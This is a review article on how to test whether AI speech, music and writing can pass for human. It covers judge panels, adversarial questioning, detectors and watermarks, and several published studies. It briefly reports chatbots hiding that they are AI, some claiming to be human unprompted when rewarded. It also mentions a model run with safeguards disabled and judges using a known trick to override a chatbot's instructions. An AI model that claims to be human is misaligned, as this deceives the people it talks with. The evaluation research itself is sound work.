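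No test can include every expert, but a large enough random panel can put a likely upper limit on the share who can tell AI output from human work. If 10% of experts could identify the AI, a random panel of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So if none of the 29 can tell, it is unlikely that more than 10% of all experts can. Lowering that limit to 1% with the same confidence would take a panel of 299. Such panels are impossible in small professions, as the three Czech voice examiners show.

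A search for exceptional judges also turns up lucky ones. If 100 people guess on 20 pairs each, on average about two will get 15 or more right, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A high score should therefore count only if the judge repeats it on new items.

### A qualifying test

Organisers could find capable judges with a two-round qualifying test for people with a relevant background, such as five years of directing voice actors. Candidates would judge 20 pairs in the first round, and those who got at least 15 right would go on to the second. There they would judge 50 new pairs and need at least 33 right to qualify. If 100 candidates were all guessing, there would be about a 3% chance that any of them qualified. A judge whose long-run score is 80% would qualify about four times in five, but one whose score is 65% would qualify only about one time in eight, so the test would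 reject many people with some skill.

The price depends mainly on how long the items are. Russell and colleagues paid about $865 for each judge who read 300 articles and explained every verdict, or nearly $3 an article. At that rate, the first round alone would cost about $11,500 for 100 candidates. Short audio clips with no written explanations should cost much less.

The qualifying items should not come from the AI system being tested. Suppose they do. If 95 of the 100 candidates are guessing and five have a long-run score of 80%, about six will pass the first round, four through skill and two through luck. All six will have scored at least 75%, but their average long-run score is only 70%, so counting the first-round results in the final verdict would exaggerate how detectable the AI is.

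Testing judges on new items removes luck from their scores. But if the judges were chosen because they can detect a particular system's output, their scores still show only that some experts can detect it. For a milestone about the average expert, organisers should define the group by background and include everyone's results, even those of people who do badly.

Using a different AI system for the qualifying round avoids this problem, but skill at detecting one system may not carry over to another. The reader who failed on o1-Pro would have qualified easily on GPT-4o. The qualifying system should be recent and produce the kind of material used in the main test.

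Research on super-recognisers also suggests that screening tests for judges have limits. Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super‐recognizers*, used simulated data to show that selecting people with even an ideally calibrated laboratory test improves accuracy only modestly. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* adds that researchers still don't agree on how to identify super-recognisers, whose reported performance can vary a lot between tasks. A judge who qualifies on ten-second clips may therefore have no special skill with a whole audiobook.

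## Judges who try to expose the machine

Even a well-qualified judge can miss an AI if the test gives them little chance to expose it. Judges at the 1991 Loebner contest, for example, had little time and were not allowed to use trickery. An *adversarial judge* is free, instructed and motivated to expose the machine. Organisers decide how adversarial their judges can be by setting four conditions: freedom to ask questions, time, incentive and tools.

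### What each dial does

Tests vary in how freely judges can ask questions, from only reading a finished transcript to asking anything they like. Judges who can ask their own questions can choose ones that people and machines answer differently, and the time available determines how many they can ask. The table shows how often a judge would identify the AI in a pair, assuming that each question has a fixed chance of drawing an answer that conclusively reveals the AI and that the judge guesses if no answer does.

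| Questions asked | 1% chance per question | 5% chance per question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 61% |
| 20 | 59% | 82% |
| 60 | 73% | 98% |

Five good questions help a judge slightly more than twenty poor ones. A judge could ask sixty questions in the two-hour interrogations that some forecasting questions require. The extra time will usually help less than one might expect from that number, because real answers are rarely conclusive and a judge learns little from repeating similar questions.

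Letting judges ask anything helps little if they don't know what to ask. Rahimov and colleagues set no limits on questions, but in the paired chats with an AI told to act human, the most common topic was the weather. Rathi and colleagues suggest that not knowing what to ask may also explain why students who questioned their partners did barely better than students who read the transcripts. They also consider the possibility that even good questions did not reliably expose the model.

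Incentives affect how hard judges try and which verdict they lean towards. Rahimov and colleagues paid $0.50 for taking part in a paired chat and another $0.50 for a correct verdict. A judge who raised their accuracy from 60% to 90% by trying harder would earn, on average, 15 cents more for a session of about nine minutes. To avoid adding bias, the bonus should be the same for recognising a person as for catching an AI.

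Judges' tools range from a replay button to a web search or an AI detector. If the detector is accurate enough, the judge only needs to report its result.

### Fixed transcripts and live questioning

The study that introduced imitation detectability also compared passive judges with adversarial ones. Its published version, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), reports 72,191 tests, nearly three times as many as an earlier version. In these tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell answers from 636 people apart from those of 37 AI systems. The human judges' average results in the three language tasks were the same as in the earlier version.

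In the conversation task, judges read finished conversations on set topics. They recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the AI ones, which gives a d' of 0.34. Longer conversations helped them only slightly.

In a live version, each judge questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at the same time, for up to 20 exchanges, and then said which was which. The judges were right every time. A d' of 0.34 would give only about 60% accuracy in pairs, so the change of format cannot explain their perfect score. GPT-3.5 had also done better than most of the other models in the transcript test, so it was not an unusually poor imitator.

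Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the perfect score. Judges chose their own topics, including personal matters and technical chemistry, and looked for answers that would distinguish the two partners. GPT-3.5 sometimes responded to sensitive questions by stating that it was an AI program. The human participants also typed on phones, so their answers differed from the AI's in length and timing. Judges could have used the timing even without asking good questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the questioning.

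Judges can no longer count on a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight flagship models, and all of them hid that they were AI when instructed to. Seven also claimed to be human without such an instruction when the task rewarded it.

Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up with Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose safeguards they had disabled. Across 188 games, the 28 judges no longer achieved a perfect score, though they did better with more exchanges, up to the limit of eight. The experiments show that a test's settings can change the result a great deal, but they don't show whether judges could expose a current model, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were superseded long ago.

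### A short chat and a longer paid one

Rahimov and colleagues ran two different tests on the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small and has been superseded. In the simple test, a judge chatted for two minutes with a single AI partner and received a flat fee. The enhanced test was their five-minute paired test with the quiz and the bonus. The human partner also earned a bonus if the judge was right, so the two humans worked together to expose the machine.

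| Instructions to the AI | Simple test, correct verdicts | Enhanced test, correct verdicts | Accuracy that pairing alone would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) | 82% |
| Act human | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 69% |

Both increases are larger than chance would usually produce. Rahimov and colleagues take them as evidence that a richer test exposes weaknesses that a simple one misses.

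However, the two tests differed in format as well as in time and pay. The last column estimates how the simple test's judges would have scored in pairs if only the format had changed. The estimate assumes that they would have called 20% of real people AI, but their actual false-alarm rate is unknown because the simple test had no human partners. On this assumption, pairing explains nearly all of the improvement against the AI told to act human, and more than half of it against the other AI. The rest may be due to the longer chat, the bonus, the quiz and the helpful human partner, or to luck.

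An experiment that varied one condition at a time would show how each affects judges' accuracy. For example, organisers could give some judges five minutes and others thirty, keeping the format, pay and model the same. They would need about 350 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%.

Studies with longer chats have reported high detection rates, but they also differ in other ways. Rahimov and colleagues cite two such studies. In a three-party test by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. In ten sessions of about seven minutes run by Restrepo Echavarría, judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. In the three-party tests that included GPT-4.5, judges spotted ELIZA only slightly more often in fifteen minutes than in five, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

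### How developers and human participants can change the result

In an adversarial test, developers can prepare as well as judges. The AI's instructions alone can make a large difference. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o three different sets of instructions, and people who read the transcripts took it for human 30%, 64% or 84% of the time. They correctly judged 73% of real people to be human. A poor result may therefore reflect poor instructions, so a milestone about what AI can do should require a test that the developers are trying to pass.

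Developers who know the judges can also tune a system to them. Suppose a developer tries ten versions on the same panel, with 100 pairs each, and the panel's long-run accuracy is 60% for every version. On average, the judges' accuracy on the luckiest version will be about 52%. Testing that version with new judges, or on more pairs with the same judges, would bring the score back to about 60%.

Tuning can also produce a real improvement that works only on certain judges. If developers adjust a system until a panel of novelists can no longer recognise its stories, copy editors might still recognise them because they look for different clues. Developers should therefore submit a final version, including its instructions, before they learn who the judges are or what they will ask. Judges who practise on the system beforehand may likewise learn to spot its particular habits, so organisers should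 say how much practice they allow.

Human participants can help the judge, as the woman did in Turing's imitation game and the paid partners did in the enhanced test, but a fair test has to limit that help. If the judge and the human participant are friends, a single question about a shared memory may be enough to identify the human, and two strangers could do the same with a password agreed in advance. A milestone could allow judges to question people they know, but the result would not be comparable with a test among strangers.

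Participants can also pretend to be machines. According to Rahimov and colleagues, some players of the online game *Human or Not?* answered as they thought an AI would. Suppose judges are right in 80% of pairs with a sincere human participant but in only 20% of pairs with one who imitates a machine. If a fifth of participants imitate a machine, overall accuracy falls to 68%, and the AI looks more human than it is. But when Zhang and colleagues asked people to imitate a machine in their live test, judges still distinguished them from GPT-3.5 every time.

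Before the test, organisers should publish every participant's instructions and pay, and disclose any contact between developers and judges. They should also decide in advance what to do with games in which a participant breaks the rules, because removing such games once they know the verdicts can shift the result in either direction.

### The best score any judge could reach

The judge can also be software, which may detect patterns that people miss. The difference between AI and human output limits how accurate any judge can be. The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures this difference. It is 0 if AI produces every possible item as often as humans do, and 1 if the two never produce the same item.

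Suppose a judge sees one item, which is equally likely to be AI or human. Any fixed rule for judging it amounts to a set A of items that the judge calls AI. If P(A) is the share of AI items in that set and Q(A) is the share of human items in it, the judge is right with probability

½P(A) + ½[1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½[P(A) − Q(A)]

P(A) is the hit rate and Q(A) is the false-alarm rate. TV is the largest difference between them that any choice of A can produce, so

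accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

A judge reaches this limit by answering "AI" whenever the AI produces such an item more often than people do.

For example, suppose people's answers and an AI's answers differ only in length. People's answers are 50% short, 30% medium and 20% long, while the AI's are 20% short, 30% medium and 50% long. A judge who labels only the long answers as AI has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. No other rule gives a bigger gap between these rates, so TV is 0.3 and the best possible accuracy is 65%.

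The limit applies to judging one item at a time. Detection gets easier when the judge sees more items from the same source. Suppose all the answers in a batch come from one source, and the judge calls the batch AI if most answers are long, calls it human if most are short, and guesses if the numbers are equal. If the answers are independent, this judge is right 88% of the time with 10 answers and 98% with 30. Whenever TV is above zero, the best possible accuracy approaches 100% as the number of independent samples grows. A milestone therefore needs to specify how much material from one source the judge may examine together.

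The formula also gives a minimum for TV based on a judge's accuracy. If a judge's long-run accuracy on single items is 70%, TV must be at least 0.4. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 0, so TV could have any value.

### Classifiers, detectors and chatbots as judges

Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on labelled answers from people and AI systems, then tested them on answers not used in training. The table compares the classifiers with human judges. Each score averages the percentage of human answers and the percentage of AI answers identified correctly.

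| Task | Human judges | d' | Classifier | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for images | 56.5% | 0.34 | 77.5% | 1.54 |
| Conversation | 56.5% | 0.34 | 66% | 0.83 |
| Naming objects in an image | 58% | 0.41 | 81% | 1.86 |
| Eye movements over an image | 56.5% | 0.33 | 79.5% | 1.65 |

In the conversation task, the classifier saw only single sentences, while people read whole conversations. The two also relied on different clues. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. People did better than the classifier in one task, naming the main colour of an image.

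Much of the classifiers' advantage came from training. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on only as many examples as people saw in an experiment with feedback, people beat the classifiers on captions and roughly matched them on conversations. Classifiers also had more trouble with AI systems missing from their training. On those systems, they still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse than people on conversations. Software judges, like human experts, can therefore become outdated.

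Commercial text detectors can be far more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with an open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Pangram's hit rate was close to 100% and its false-alarm rate close to zero, and its performance largely held up on passages under 50 words. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to at most 1 in 200 human texts without missing much AI text. If 1% of texts are AI-made, about two-thirds of the texts flagged by a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200 and a hit rate near 100% would be AI-made.

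Other software has done less well on social media posts. hi-tech.ua's *AI can't fake toxicity* reports that classifiers recognised posts written by nine open AI models, most of them small, with 70–80% accuracy. Anyone who claims that software can or cannot detect AI text therefore needs to name the detector, the kind of text and the AI system that wrote it.

General-purpose chatbots have done much worse as judges in some tests. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each asked hidden partners up to ten questions. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that they identified only 3 AI participants in 98 tests. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, reports 3 in 238, but that total includes 140 tests with human partners.

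The chatbots leaned heavily towards answering "human", which by itself would produce a low hit rate. But they also gave AI partners a higher average probability of being human (88%) than they gave real people (78%), and changing the cut-off for answering "AI" would not correct that mistake. They most often asked about feelings, memories and behaviour, and judged mainly by whether the partner's personality and emotions seemed authentic. All seven chatbots have since been superseded, and newer models may judge better. GPT-5 had already beaten people at picking out its own short answers about stories.

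Bias can also make a chatbot look like a worse judge than it is. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o read the same transcripts as their students and concluded that it was significantly worse at the task, with 49% accuracy against the students' 60%. But GPT-4o recognised 25% of the AI partners and 92% of the humans, a d' of 0.73. The students recognised 53% and 73%, a d' of 0.69. GPT-4o distinguished AI from humans about as well as the students did, but it answered "human" 81% of the time in a test where 64% of the partners were AI.

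### Watermarks and "unaided" judges

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to an AI system's output so that matching software can recognise it, even though a listener may not hear it. If judges can use that software and the watermark is reliable, they will identify almost every AI recording, even if the voice sounds exactly like a human actor. The test then measures whether the developer added a watermark, so one system could pass while another that sounds identical failed because it had a watermark. File metadata that names the software used to make a recording creates the same problem.

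A specification should describe judges as "unaided" or list the tools they may use. "Unaided" needs a definition, because audio engineers normally use good headphones, replay passages and look at plots of their frequencies. A voice milestone could allow all of these but exclude AI detectors, watermark readers and file metadata. A milestone about whether a court could establish that a recording is genuine should allow every tool the court could use.

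In a conversational test, the rules on tools need to cover the human participants as well as the judges. A participant who looks up facts during the chat may seem more like an AI, and one who pastes in a chatbot's answers no longer provides a human comparison. Judges and participants working from home could open a detector or chatbot in another window, so a test that bans these tools needs supervised computers or another way to enforce the ban.

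## Tests of speech and music

Speech researchers usually ask listeners how good a synthetic voice sounds. Only a few recent studies have asked listeners whether a voice is synthetic, and only those are directly relevant to the voice-actor milestone.

### Opinion scores and what they miss

In 2017 Google presented Tacotron 2, which converts text into a map of sound frequencies over time and then converts the map into audio. Quartz reported that Google's researchers claimed near-human accuracy. Listeners gave the system a mean opinion score of 4.53 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for human recordings.

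If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, someone who saw only the two ratings for each pair of clips could pick out the AI clip about 52% of the time. But a faint metallic edge in every AI clip might lower the system's score by only a few hundredths of a point and still let someone listening for it identify every AI clip. Tacotron 2 also produced only one woman's voice, so its score applied only to that voice. *TTSDS2* notes that scores from different studies are hard to compare.

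Researchers also use *comparative mean opinion scores*. Listeners hear the AI version and the human recording of a sentence and rate one against the other, typically from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In a *MUSHRA* test, listeners rate several versions side by side from 0 to 100, with a human recording hidden among them. Hearing the versions together makes small differences easier to notice, but listeners are still rating quality rather than identifying which version is human.

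### The Human Fooling Rate study

*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text-to-speech systems with near-human scores could also deceive listeners. It describes an evaluation of ten systems but gives results for seven, five open-source and two commercial. The 135 listeners, all native speakers of American English, heard one clip at a time and said whether it was human or synthetic. The study's "Human Fooling Rate" is how often listeners judged AI clips to be human. The researchers also measured how often listeners judged real recordings to be human.

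In its developers' tests, listeners had slightly preferred StyleTTS2, an open-source system, to the human reader of LJSpeech, a standard set of recordings (a comparative score of +0.28). In the deception test, listeners judged 61% of its clips and 78% of the real recordings to be human. That gives a d' of 0.50, enough to pick out the AI clip in about 64% of pairs, even though the system had been trained on those recordings.

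The two StyleTTS2 results come from different experiments, but a second part of the study allows a closer comparison because it gives both kinds of result for the same two voices. The voices belong to professional actors who recorded expressive, conversational speech for the Expresso collection. The d' values in the table are calculated from the reported rates.

| Source of the speech | Taken for human | MUSHRA rating | d' |
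|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71.5% | 85.4 | −0.02 |
| The actors | 70.7% | 74.8 | |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 69.9% | 80.4 | 0.02 |
| F5-TTS | 50.3% | 70.8 | 0.54 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 44.6% | 68.2 | 0.68 |
| XTTS | 41.8% | 76.6 | 0.75 |
| StyleTTS2 | 38.6% | 71.2 | 0.83 |
| VoiceCraft | 30.5% | 49.0 | 1.05 |

XTTS got a slightly higher rating than the actors, but listeners mistook it for a human much less often than they correctly identified the actors as human. Varadhan and colleagues suggest that raters reward a close match to the human recording and overlook small flaws. When 15 listeners marked the flaws that made a clip sound synthetic, they noted a digital voice quality 36% of the time for open-source systems, 9% for commercial ones and 7% for the actors.

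The two commercial results are strong evidence that AI can pass for a voice actor with ordinary listeners. The same listeners easily detected VoiceCraft, which served as a positive control. The published margins of error imply a 90% interval for the gap between ElevenLabs and the actors, from about 6 points below the actors to 4 points above. A five-point margin on accuracy allows a gap of 10 points either way, so both ElevenLabs and PlayHT pass. The margins of error appear to treat every rating as independent even though each listener rated many clips, but both systems would still pass if the intervals were 50% wider. A more serious limitation is that all these clips imitate just two actors.

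Varadhan and colleagues recommend testing against recordings that listeners readily accept as human, because a system can match a dull reader without sounding lifelike. Yet listeners accepted the actors as human 71% of the time, the same rate as for the readers in LibriSpeech, a standard collection with many speakers. The convincing commercial clips may have made listeners more suspicious of the actors.

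### Cloned and invented voices

The Queen Mary University of London study *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that kind of suspicion. The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, and to invent another 40 voices with matching genders and accents. Listeners heard one sentence per voice and said whether it was human or AI-generated. One group of 50 heard the human recordings and the invented voices, another group heard the human recordings and the clones, and a third heard all three.

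| Test | AI voices | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and invented voices | Invented | 59% | 19% | 1.30 |
| Humans and clones | Clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| All three kinds | Invented | 61% | 28% | 0.86 |
| | Clones | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |

The value of 0.86 is calculated from the rates, because the published d' of 2.93 does not fit them.

Listeners labeled 19% of the human recordings as AI when the recordings were mixed with invented voices, but 38% when the same recordings were mixed with clones. The other voices in a test therefore affect how often listeners mistake a real person for AI.

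The d' for clones was significantly above zero in the mixed test but not in the first. Both values are small, and the spread between listeners makes an average d' much above 0.2 unlikely, so accuracy in pairs would probably be at most about 56%, close to the 55% limit. Queen Mary University of London's headline, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is therefore roughly right about the clones, but listeners could often identify the invented voices. The voice-actor milestone does not specify whether the AI may copy a particular actor or must invent a narrator, which these results suggest is harder.

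The human speakers were aged 18 to 33 and read single sentences. The researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, and regenerated AI clips that had obvious flaws.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same company's cloning service but kept the untidiness of ordinary speech. They cloned the voices of 220 people who had recorded themselves reading sentences and answering open questions. The 300 listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real recordings. This gives a d' of 0.73, equivalent to about 70% accuracy at picking the clone from a pair containing one clone and one real recording.

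The clones may have been worse than those in the Queen Mary study, because the researchers made each one from only two short recordings. Some real speakers were also easy to identify. Six real clips contained mouth clicks, background noise and several "ums", and every listener who heard one of those clips judged it correctly. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that contained both kinds of speech. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so length may explain part of the difference. An audiobook producer would edit out many of the noises heard in the real clips, so the cleaned recordings in the Queen Mary study are closer to an actor's finished work.

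Barrington and colleagues also asked 304 other listeners whether two clips came from the same person. The typical listener answered "same" in 83% of trials that paired a real speaker with their clone, 100% of trials with two clips of one real speaker, and 11% of trials with two people with similar voices. A clone can therefore sound like the right person and still sound artificial to someone listening for AI.

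Müller and Choong's online listening game covered 138 speech systems. Players correctly labelled 64% of real clips as real and 61% of clips from commercial systems as AI-generated, a d' of about 0.65. For one older type of system, they identified about 75% of the generated clips, a d' of 1.05.

In a 2021 version of the game, players caught 72.9% of fakes and recognised 72.7% of real clips. In the 2026 study, players caught 71.2% and recognised 64.1%. Their d' fell from 1.21 to 0.92, so they became worse at telling the two apart, probably because the fakes had improved. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people have become more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. However, more distrustful listeners should catch more fakes, and the 2026 players caught slightly fewer.

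### Expressive and longer speech

An actor's performance depends on *prosody*, the pitch, stress and rhythm of speech. *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025) tested how much pitch matters by taking recordings of people reading children's stories and reducing the variation in pitch to 30% of the original. The 28 listeners rated these flattened recordings about as unnatural as voice clones made with XTTS, and less natural than clones from ElevenLabs. A test that uses a monotonous reader as its human comparison would therefore favour the AI.

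Ratings of the ElevenLabs clones did not differ significantly from ratings of the unaltered human recordings. Listeners were told to give the human recording the top mark, so the ratings partly reflect whether they could identify it. But the clips lasted only seconds, and a non-significant result from 28 people does not establish equivalence.

Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* comes closer to a detection test. Listeners hear two versions of the same line and choose the one that sounds more human. Some of the clips are human recordings, which serve as an anchor for the AI scores. Design Arena converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that listeners choose A over B is

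P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

where R is each one's rating. A system rated 35 points below the human recordings would win 45% of its comparisons with them, so a five-point margin corresponds to 35 Elo points. However, the ratings also depend on comparisons between AI systems, so a milestone should use the share of votes that a system wins directly against the human recordings.

The benchmark keeps its 500 scored prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to tune systems to the test. But its "expert listeners" are vetted native speakers rather than people who work with voices. Most clips last about 15 seconds or less, and Design Arena leaves out dramatic fiction and other speech that calls for acting. The human anchor is also a little artificial, because a native speaker reads a transcript of someone else's conversation, including the hesitations.

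Askable Labs (2026) measured raters' preferences for emotional speech. Raters compared 100 recordings of people describing experiences, such as moments of frustration or excitement, with versions of the same words generated by 17 AI systems. The recordings were 10 seconds to three minutes long. By October 2026, after about 15,000 comparisons, eight systems ranked above the human recordings. The top four systems also beat the human recordings on naturalness and on emotion and tone.

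These results do not show that the AI voices passed for human. Many human clips were noisy or muffled, and when raters complained about recording quality, the human clip lost about three-quarters of the time. One rater preferred a human clip because it sounded "exactly like a real person", even though the audio resembled a bad phone line. The human speakers were interviewees, who often described emotional events in a matter-of-fact way, and voice actors would probably have been harder to beat. Raters also complained more than a thousand times about flat delivery, which suggests that many AI voices can still be identified by how they convey emotion.

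Audiobooks would test whether an AI voice stays convincing for hours. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Can AI audiobooks narrate better than humans?*, reports on a study in which people found AI-narrated audiobooks more engaging and higher in quality than those narrated by humans. This result also shows a preference rather than whether listeners can tell AI narration from human narration.

### Spoken conversation

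AI systems did much worse in spoken conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking to nine speech-to-speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 397 people listened to dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds and judged whether the second speaker was human. In English, they judged the systems human in 7% to 31% of dialogues and real people human in 87%. Listeners could tell even the best system, Kimi K1.5, from real people with a d' of about 1.6.

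The researchers made the test easier for the AI by discarding dialogues in which a system revealed that it was an AI, evening out the pauses, and removing many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate. But some of the human dialogues came from existing collections rather than the researchers' own studio, so differences in recording may have helped the judges.

The systems' logic and memory were close to human level in short conversations. They sounded artificial mainly because of their regular rhythm, weak stress on important words and lack of natural hesitation. Li and colleagues also used two text-to-speech systems to voice whole scripted dialogues. In English, judges thought 38% of the dialogues from the better of the two were human, a higher share than for any of the nine conversational systems.

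The judges overheard these conversations and could not ask questions, so the study does not show how the systems would do against an adversarial judge. Data collection ended in September 2025, and newer systems may do better. The voice-actor milestone would test a similar ability if listeners could ask for retakes, although it does not require conversation.

### Songs that sound human and songs that sound like an artist

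In a survey for the streaming service Deezer (2025), 9,000 people heard three tracks, two made by AI and one by humans, and 97% "failed" to identify them. O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants failed if they got any track wrong. Someone who flipped a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time, so the participants did worse than guessing.

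A tendency to answer "human" could explain this. If listeners heard no difference and called each track human 80% of the time, they would get all three right 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 3%, of the time. But listeners who could hear some difference, with a d' of 0.5, would also fail 97% of the time if they called 18% of AI tracks and 8% of human tracks AI. The combined figure therefore can't show whether people could hear a difference. The only human track came from a 1970 album by the rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), so the result may also depend on how people react to that one recording.

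Figueiredo and colleagues used more songs, pairing AI songs that users of the music service Suno had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists. When listeners named one song in a pair as AI, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, 66% for pairs that sounded similar, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. Listeners often mentioned vocals and lyrics when they explained their choices, and flaws in these may be easier to hear when the music is similar.

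The 53% was not significantly above chance, but it rests on roughly 350 answers, too few to rule out an accuracy above 55%. The random pairs also drew on only ten songs. Listeners could answer "both", "neither" or "can't say", and the percentages leave out those answers, which made up 43% of the total, so the score may exclude people who were unsure.

In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80% of participants said the human-made calm song was AI-generated, and 77% said the AI-generated one was human-made. These rates give a d' of about −1.6, so listeners could tell the songs apart but attributed them to the wrong source. The figures come from one song of each kind and may not generalize to other calm music.

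Results also depend on the AI system. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared 38 songs from Suno with 38 from Stable Audio, and listeners rated the humanness of Suno's songs at 3.64 on average and Stable Audio's at 2.88. A claim about "AI music" in general could therefore be true of only some services.

These studies all tested whether music sounds human-made, but none tested whether a song sounds like one particular artist, as the Taylor Swift milestone requires. The AI in Chang and Jing's melody study was trained on one composer's songs, but listeners did not judge whether its melodies fitted that composer's style.

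The identity test by Barrington and colleagues suggests one way to measure likeness. Listeners could hear a known Swift song and a new one, and say whether both were by the same artist. The test would need to assess songwriting and voice separately. Otherwise, listeners could accept a song she would never have written because it used a good clone of her voice, or reject a perfect imitation of her songwriting because someone else sang it.

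### The voice-actor milestone, term by term

The milestone's wording does not mention emotion, but a voice actor's work usually requires a wide emotional range, so the table includes it.

| Term | Closest evidence | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Expert listener | Two forensic voice examiners in the Czech Republic; vetted native speakers at Design Arena | Casting directors, audio engineers and voice actors as judges |
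| Voice actor | Varadhan and colleagues: two commercial systems matched two professional actors | A wider range of actors, and invented voices against actors |
| Written passage | Barrington and colleagues: detection with clips of up to 53 seconds | Detection over several pages or a chapter |
| Emotional range | Askable Labs: preferences for emotional speech; Varadhan and colleagues: detection with expressive conversation | Detection with acted scenes, such as a character who shouts, whispers or cries |

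Researchers have directly tested only two professional actors, and only with lay listeners. The evidence on long passages and strong emotion consists mainly of preferences.

Good results on separate terms might not hold when a test combines them. For example, the interval for ElevenLabs against the two actors allows a d' of up to about 0.16, a difference that listeners would hardly notice in a short clip. In a passage nine times as long, d' could grow to about 0.5 if every part of the recording provided independent evidence, and listeners would then pick out the AI in 64% of pairs. An audio engineer might need much less time to spot the AI, because editors listen for flaws such as a repeated breath or an identical pause before every line of dialogue.

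## Tests of writing and conversation

AI has passed for human far more often in typed than in spoken conversation. Li and colleagues tested nine speech systems, and none passed for human in more than 31% of English dialogues. When judges compared GPT-4.5 with a real person in typed chats, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

### The three-party test of GPT-4.5

The 73% figure comes from a study that Jones and Bergen released in March 2025 and published in PNAS in May 2026. In the study, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from Prolific took turns as judges and as human comparisons, and played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

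Some models received only a short prompt, which told them to convince the judge they were human and gave the rules of the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who used slang. The table shows how often judges took each AI for the human.

| AI | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 |
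| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from about 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges.

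The earlier two-party test also suggests that the persona matters. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4o a persona in that test, and undergraduates called it human slightly more often than they did real people. At the d-prime from that test, judges would choose GPT-4o over a person in about 55% of pairs. In the three-party test, where GPT-4o had no persona, undergraduates chose it in only 17% of pairs.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Bergen was more cautious in an interview with UC San Diego, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A milestone for what AI can do with good instructions should use the persona result, while one for how an ordinary chatbot comes across should use the lower result without a persona.

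The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants against every AI, and were right 61% of the time overall, compared with 47%. They could ask fellow students about the latest slang or where to eat on campus, and they asked more logic and maths questions. But they also did better than Prolific participants who used the same kinds of question, with one exception, so their choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gap. The AI's young persona also competed with people of different ages, who were about 21 in the undergraduate games and 39 on average in the Prolific games.

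### Which questions exposed the AI

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may simply have been more skilled. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love.

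The two-party test of GPT-4 provides weak evidence that particular questions help judges tell an AI from a person. Jones and Bergen report that judges were right 75% of the time when they asked about human experiences, 78% when they asked about logic or maths, and 80% when they accused their partner of being an AI. But about three-quarters of the judges had an AI partner, because the researchers divided them among GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA and real people. A judge who always answered "AI" would therefore also have been right about 75% of the time. Assigning questions to judges at random would give a clearer answer.

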